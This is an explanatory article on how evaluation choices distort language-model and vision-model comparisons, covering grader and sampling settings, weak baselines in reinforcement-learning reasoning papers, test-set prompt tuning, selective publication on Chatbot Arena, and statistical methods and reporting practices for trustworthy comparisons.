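The choice of grading program alone can create or remove a large gap between models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The base version of Qwen3-14B beat the instruction-tuned version by 88.8% to 78.0% with the standard grader, but only by 85.2% to 84.4% with a different grader, Math-Verify. For Kimi-K2, changing the grader reversed the order of the two versions, which were 0.4 points apart with either grader.

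In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how other settings affect the scores of nine models that write out their reasoning. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens, moved them by up to 8. Running the same test on different computers changed one model's score by up to 8 points. Two evaluation programs agreed on one model's score but scored another at 22.2% and 17.7%.

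These swings are large partly because the tests are small. AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a benchmark, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. A small model, R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The difference between two single runs would therefore have a standard deviation of nearly 7 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on such tests. Averaging over runs reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from having only 30 questions. By the usual formula, a single run has a standard error of about 8 points, and only about a third of the variance comes from differences between runs.

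Evaluating every model with the same settings can be as unfair as training every architecture with the same recipe. Instruction-tuned models do worse without the chat template, the formatting used in their training, while some base models may do better without it. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. Evaluators should tune these settings on questions outside the test set to avoid fitting them to the test.

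### Weak baselines in reasoning research

Many recent papers try to improve mathematical reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded responses more likely. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several of these models in a standard set-up, with suitable settings for each. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
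|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting point) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10–15%, but the new tests showed no significant improvement. Of the models built on R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on the models they were trained from, but on MATH-500 they still scored below the instruction-tuned version that the Qwen team had already released.

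Several gains on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025. LIMR scored ten points above its starting model on the 2024 test and about one point below it on the 2025 test. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting, which is plausible for a 30-question test that many groups check while developing their models. But the 2025 questions are harder, and the starting model solved fewer than three of them on average, so a real improvement might also have been less visible.

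Some gains remained after careful re-testing. OpenThinker, which was trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. In most of them, the score for the model before training was well below what its developers or Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. Chandak and colleagues suggest the causes include unsuitable temperatures, limits on answer length and programs that failed to extract correct answers. If so, training may have mainly taught the model to handle the test format.

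One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that even meaningless rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 24.6 points with rewards for wrong answers, compared with 28.8 points with rewards for correct ones. The paper's starting score was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. Random rewards therefore brought the model to about 70%, only about 6 points above the better-measured baseline.

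That subtraction may remove too much, because better settings might also have raised the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures from different set-ups, but a fair test would score the model before and after training under the same settings. Their analysis shows that the papers had not established how much the training helped, though it may still have had an effect. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and the individual answers behind their scores.

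Another of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), includes a useful control. It reports that putting its training example in the prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500. This 24.4-point gain equals the one *Spurious Rewards* lists for reinforcement learning on a single example. The one-example paper argues that its training did more than fix the format, since a language model acting as judge gave nearly the same accuracy as the rule-based grader. But the untrained model repeated itself at the end of up to about 20% of its answers, which can prevent it from giving a final result. Learning to stop repeating itself would raise accuracy under either grader without making the model better at mathematics.

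The effect also depends on the model. *Spurious Rewards* found that rewards that worked for Qwen often failed for Llama 3 and OLMo 2. *Mirage or Method?*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes such conflicting results to how well a model suits the task before training.

### Correcting the score of a tuned prompt

Some developers use programs that search for a good prompt by trying many and keeping the one that scores best. This is test-tuning if the same questions provide the final score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN, which works as follows:

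1. The search program uses its budget to produce a shortlist of prompts, which the researcher then freezes.
2. The researcher takes a pool of questions that the search has not used and splits it randomly into two halves.
3. Each prompt's score on the first half determines its weight.
4. The researcher calculates the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 with ten random splits and averages the results.
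6. For the confidence interval, the researcher gives each question a random multiplier 2,000 times and measures how much the estimate varies. The calculation includes each question's influence on the weights as well as on the final scores.

The weight of prompt k, with score s_k on the first half, is

w_k = exp(s_k/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ)

The sum runs over all the prompts on the shortlist, and the constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best prompt. Smooth weights make the statistics more reliable than picking a single winner does, because one question can change the winner when two prompts are nearly tied. In simulations of such near-ties, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time when the method picked one winner, compared with between 93.7% and 96.0% with smooth weights.

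The team tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with eleven models, two search programs and four budgets. The winning prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value across the four combinations of subject and search program, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of that value. This difference could change a decision. For example, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with its default prompt and 21.4% with the best tuned prompt, but SIREN estimated its score after tuning at 19.3%, slightly below the default.

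However, the reference value applies to a user who picks a prompt at random according to SIREN's weights. The team set τ to 1, which makes those weights almost equal. Two prompts that score 35% and 30% would get weights of about 51% and 49%, but most users would deploy the better one. The team also compared each method's estimate with the accuracy its own choice of prompt would achieve on fresh questions. The average errors were almost identical, at 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right about whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. Much of the 1-to-3-point difference therefore comes from assuming that users pick prompts at random. In this experiment, picking the winner on questions not used in the search caused little bias.

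*SOTA or Luck?* offers a similar correction for whole leaderboards. It repeatedly resamples the benchmark's tasks to estimate how much luck has raised the score at each rank. As a check, it ranked models on a random half of the tasks and compared their corrected scores with their scores on the other half. Across 200 random splits per benchmark, the correction removed most of the bias in the winner's score. Such methods can't account for models that a developer tested but never listed.

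### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that compares language models by popular vote, let developers test models privately in this way. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which on the usual scale has the form

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

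A lead of 100 points means that model A should win about 64% of its contests with model B.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many versions of a model under anonymous labels and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. The conference version of the paper adds that one company tested 27 versions before releasing a model that took second place. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

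They also ran a small experiment on the site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B received scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine in between. In a simulation, publishing only the best of several versions produced large gains, but the paper is inconsistent about their size, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

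LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects both figures. It points out that the simulation's result depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation used 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each and found a gain of about 11 points, which fades as new votes arrive. The response adds that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, that any developer may test privately, and that the policy had been public since March 2024.

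The best-of-k formula supports the operators' estimate. If a model wins about half its contests, its score has a standard error of roughly 6 points after 3,000 votes. The highest score among 50 identical models should then be about 2.2 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. That is enough to change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard, as the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B showed, but far less than 100 points.

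A developer can also gain by finding a version that voters actually prefer. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, argues that helping developers choose their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable for users but less fair to a competitor who entered only one version. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that the site's first reply did not address this selective publication.

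Private testing also gives developers more of visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. When they fine-tuned a model on different data mixtures, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Such fine-tuning is training on the test task, and smaller developers have difficulty matching it because they have less access to the data. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

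Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. The site, now called Arena, has made a narrower change. Under its policy as updated on 30 April 2026, a model tested before release gets only a preliminary score at launch, and its developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. The score stays preliminary until enough new votes have come in after release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately, so other people can't tell how many attempts preceded a published score.

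## How should a comparison be run and reported?

A finished score does not show how many attempts came before it or which images guided them. Researchers who want others to trust a comparison therefore have to limit their choices before training starts and keep a record of them. For two models that a group can train itself, the order of work is as follows:

1. Write down the question. Whether one architecture beats another under a given recipe is a different question from whether it wins after someone has tuned both, and the answers can differ.
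2. Choose the baseline and list what will stay fixed. Rerun the baseline with an up-to-date recipe and check its score against the best published one, because almost any method can beat a badly trained baseline.
3. Set each model's tuning budget and search ranges before seeing any scores. Otherwise it is tempting to go on tuning the new model until it wins.
4. Set aside part of the training data and use it to choose all the settings, including when to stop training. Any luck in the choice then inflates a score that nobody will report as the result.
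5. Freeze the settings and the method of analysis, then score the test set once. A setting changed after this point would be fitted to the test images.
6. Repeat the training with new seeds and, where possible, new splits of the data, because a single run can't show whether a lead comes from the method or from luck. Scoring these runs on the test set is harmless if the researcher fixed their number in advance, reports them all and changes nothing in response.
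7. Score the models on a second test set, such as ImageNet-V2. Published recipes may already contain some fitting to the first one, which a new selection split can't remove.

### Deciding before the scores arrive

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is guidance by nine countries and the European Union for outside evaluators of language models. It recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down, review and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work on the model. Someone who has already seen the results can choose the analysis that favours their model.

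A written plan also specifies what to hold constant. Under the Network's guidance, evaluators should always score every model's answers by the same criteria, but whether to use the same prompts and sampling settings depends on the question. A fixed prompt suits a test of that prompt, but an evaluator who wants to find out what each model can do should look for a prompt that works well for that model. Researchers who train models must likewise choose between a shared recipe and equal tuning.

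Rerunning the baseline is not always possible. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) observe in *How to train your ViT?* that it is impractical for most groups working on vision transformers to retrain every rival model, especially those trained on very large datasets. They also list details that are hard to match across papers, such as the exact code for distorting images, the learning-rate schedule and how test images are prepared. In their study, they trained and tested all the models in the same set-up.

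### A separate split for choosing settings

A selection split can be small. In the same study, Steiner and colleagues set aside 1% of ImageNet's training images, about 13,000, as a "minival" split. They searched 28 configurations, combining two levels of regularisation, seven levels of image distortion and two strengths of weight decay. They selected models by accuracy on the minival split and reported their main results on the official validation images.

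For a model with 80% accuracy, a score on 13,000 images has a standard error of about 0.35 points. If all 28 configurations were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would score about 0.7 points too high on the minival split. Its score on the official images would not be inflated, because those images played no part in the choice. A small split can still lead a researcher to pick the slightly worse of two similar configurations, which loses some accuracy but does not bias the reported score.

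The selection split needs to be a larger share of the training data when the dataset is smaller. Steiner and colleagues held back 2% of the training images in CIFAR-100 and 10% in a collection of about 3,000 pet photographs. Once researchers have chosen the settings, they can retrain the model on all the training data, including the selection split.

Evaluators of language models often have only a benchmark's test questions. The International Network suggests dividing these into three separate sets: two to five questions to examine closely for how the model behaves, 70–80% for tuning prompts and other settings, and 20–30% for the final score. It describes tuning on the questions used for the final score as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work.

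These percentages are a rule of thumb, and on a small benchmark they leave few questions for the final score. With a 500-question benchmark, 100 to 150 would remain, which gives a standard error of 3 to 4 points for a model with 80% accuracy. The Network acknowledges that the number of questions matters more than the percentage. An evaluator with a small benchmark would do better to tune on similar questions from another source and keep the whole benchmark for the final score.

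### How often one method beats the other

Repeated runs are informative only if they vary the things that could have turned out differently. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several sources of variation on five tasks, including image classification and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They changed one source at a time, 200 times, while holding the others fixed. Drawing a new sample of data usually had the largest effect. Changing the initial weights or the order of the training examples generally produced less than half as much variance. Repeating the hyperparameter search produced about as much variance as changing the initial weights.

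A full test should therefore vary all of these:

- the division of the data into training, selection and test sets
- the order of the training examples
- the random distortions applied to them
- the initial weights
- any randomness inside the model, such as skipped layers
- the hyperparameter search

The search takes most of the compute. With a budget of T configurations, repeating the whole procedure k times, including the search, requires about k × T training runs, whereas searching once and then training k times with the chosen settings requires about k + T. For 100 repetitions, Bouthillier and colleagues give 1,070 hours for the first method and 21 hours for the second.

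The cheaper method has a drawback, because all the runs share one set of hyperparameters and their scores are therefore correlated. If each score has variance V and each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of a thousand runs is no more precise than the average of ten independent ones. Varying more sources of variation lowers the correlation. When the team varied only the initial weights, as many researchers do, unlimited runs were worth at most about two complete repetitions. Varying everything except the search made them worth between 2 and 100, depending on the task, without extra computation.

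Bouthillier and colleagues then compare two methods by the probability of outperforming, P(A > B), which is the chance that method A scores higher than method B in a single run of each. To estimate it, the researcher trains the two methods in pairs, using the same data split and seeds within a pair and new ones for the next pair. The estimate is the share of pairs in which A scores higher.

They suggest treating 0.75 as a meaningful probability. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and vary independently, this corresponds to an average lead of about 0.29 points. The number of pairs needed to detect a probability γ is

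N ≥ [(1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × (γ − 0.5))]²

where each 1.645 comes from allowing a 5% error rate, once for false wins and once for missed ones. For γ = 0.75 the formula gives 29 pairs, and for γ = 0.6 it gives 181.

Suppose A wins 20 of 29 pairs, a share of 0.69. To get a 95% interval, the researcher draws 29 pairs at random with replacement, calculates A's share of wins, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The interval here is about 0.52 to 0.86. Bouthillier and colleagues accept A as better if the lower end is above 0.5, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and the upper end is above 0.75. A passes, but with 19 wins it would fail because the lower end would drop to about 0.48. The rule is fairly lenient about the size of the advantage, since it requires only that 0.75 remain plausible.

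In simulations based on the five tasks, comparing a single run of each method produced false wins about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful differences. Comparing methods by their probability of outperforming, with 50 runs, reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%.

Few groups have the compute to do this on ImageNet. At 220 processor-hours for one A2 run of ResNet-50, training 29 pairs of similar networks would take nearly 13,000 processor-hours before any tuning. Five runs of each model take far less and still give a rough estimate of the variation between runs. Bouthillier and colleagues also prefer many random splits to one fixed test set, but anyone who wants to compare results with earlier ImageNet papers has to keep the official test images. They can still vary the seeds and the selection split, and separately calculate the uncertainty due to the test images.

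### An interval for two trained models

When researchers can't retrain the models at all, for example because a company offers access only over the internet, the test data are the one thing left to vary. Bouthillier and colleagues note that their method doesn't apply to such cases. The researcher can still compare the two models' answers image by image. Suppose both classify the same 10,000 images, with these results:

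| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 8,700 | 300 |
| A wrong | 240 | 760 |

A scores 90.0% and B scores 89.4%. Only the 540 images on which one model is right and the other wrong contribute to the gap, which is (300 − 240)/10,000, or 0.6 points. Its standard error is

SE = √[((300 + 240)/10,000 − 0.006²)/10,000] ≈ 0.0023

or 0.23 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.14 to 1.06 points. It excludes zero, so sampling of the images is an unlikely explanation for A's lead.

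A reader who knows only the two accuracies would have to treat them as independent. The margin of error would then be 0.84 points, and the interval, from −0.24 to 1.44, would include zero. Publishing each model's answer to every image lets readers calculate the narrower interval.

The same calculation helps in choosing the size of a test set. If two models disagree in this way on about 5.4% of images, a 10,000-image test set gives an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.65 points. Detecting a lead of 0.5 points with the same probability would take about 17,000 images.

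Neither interval corrects for earlier selection on the same images. If the researcher had tried 30 equally good configurations of A on those images and only one of B, luck could have raised A's score by up to about 0.6 points, which is the whole gap. The intervals also describe these two trained networks, not the methods that produced them. If the population accuracy of each method's networks varied from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the paired margin for comparing the methods would grow from 0.46 to about 0.72 points, and the interval would include zero.

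### What to disclose

Readers need four facts to judge a comparison: how many configurations the researchers tried for each model, including abandoned ones, which data they used to choose among them, whether they tuned anything on the test set, and whether they reran the baselines or copied their scores. The International Network asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, and to explain their final choice.

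A few lines under the results table are enough to report how the comparison was run. For the imaginary paper, they might read: "We tried 30 random configurations per model and chose among them using 13,000 training images. We scored the official validation images after making all choices. Our scores are means over five seeds. We reran ResNet-50 with the A2 recipe. Scores marked † are copied from the original papers, which selected models on the official validation images."

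The note should identify the actual images because split names are unreliable. According to Fregonara and colleagues, the published code for the vision transformer DeiT labels ImageNet's official validation images as "test" in its output, although DeiT's developers also used them for tuning.

A table that includes both test-tuned and validation-tuned scores should label them, because only the test-tuned scores are biased upward by tuning on the test images. Mixing the two changed many rankings in the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues.

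Researchers who tune properly have difficulty comparing their models fairly with published ones that were tuned on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues suggest that these researchers also tune on the test set and say so. Reporting both the properly tuned and the test-tuned scores would be better, and a single search can provide them. After choosing a configuration on the selection split and recording its test score, the researcher can evaluate the other configurations on the test set and report the highest test score in a separate, labelled column. That column allows a fairer comparison with the older papers, but only if the amount of tuning was similar.

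### What researchers do and what the rules require

Many researchers still omit basic statistics. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a team of 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is approximate because reviewers who independently assessed the same papers agreed only moderately across the questions. It covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not all papers that compare models, and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. *U-Bench* found that statistical tests are also often missing from work on medical image segmentation.

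Conferences have been asking for more detailed reporting for years. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for ACL 2021, a major language-processing conference, covers the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the range searched for each hyperparameter, the method and criterion for choosing among configurations, and the validation score corresponding to each reported test score. The more general *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* has similar items on search ranges, selection and the number of runs, and also covers the average and spread of the results.

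NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, publishes authors' checklist answers with the final paper. Its *Paper information checklist* lets authors answer "no" if they justify it, for example because error bars would take too much computation. Authors therefore have to address error bars but don't have to provide them.

A reader can't interpret an error bar without knowing which sources of variation it includes. In the example with 10,000 images, the margin is 0.46 points if it covers only the choice of images and 0.72 if it also covers the seeds. In 2023 the NeurIPS checklist covered error bars, for example across random seeds, or other information about statistical significance. In 2024 the organisers usefully added a question about which sources of variation the error bars represent. Recht (2025), who helped rebuild the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, criticises "statistics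 creep" in the checklist in *Standard error of what now*. He accepts that it is worth checking whether a randomised method gives stable results, but objects to the longer list of rules.

Official guidance is mostly voluntary. The International Network tells evaluators to report standard errors or intervals and to keep full records of their runs, including the exact version of the model and the code. It also mentions a stricter rule in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose whether to sign. That rule requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both internally and externally. The Network's document draws on draft guidelines that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. NIST took comments on them until the end of March.

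NIST has also begun to test models on data that their developers can't see in advance, starting with models that process both images and text, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* in July 2026. Hidden data stop developers from tuning directly on the questions, but if developers can submit several versions and see the scores, the number of submissions still needs a limit or a public record.
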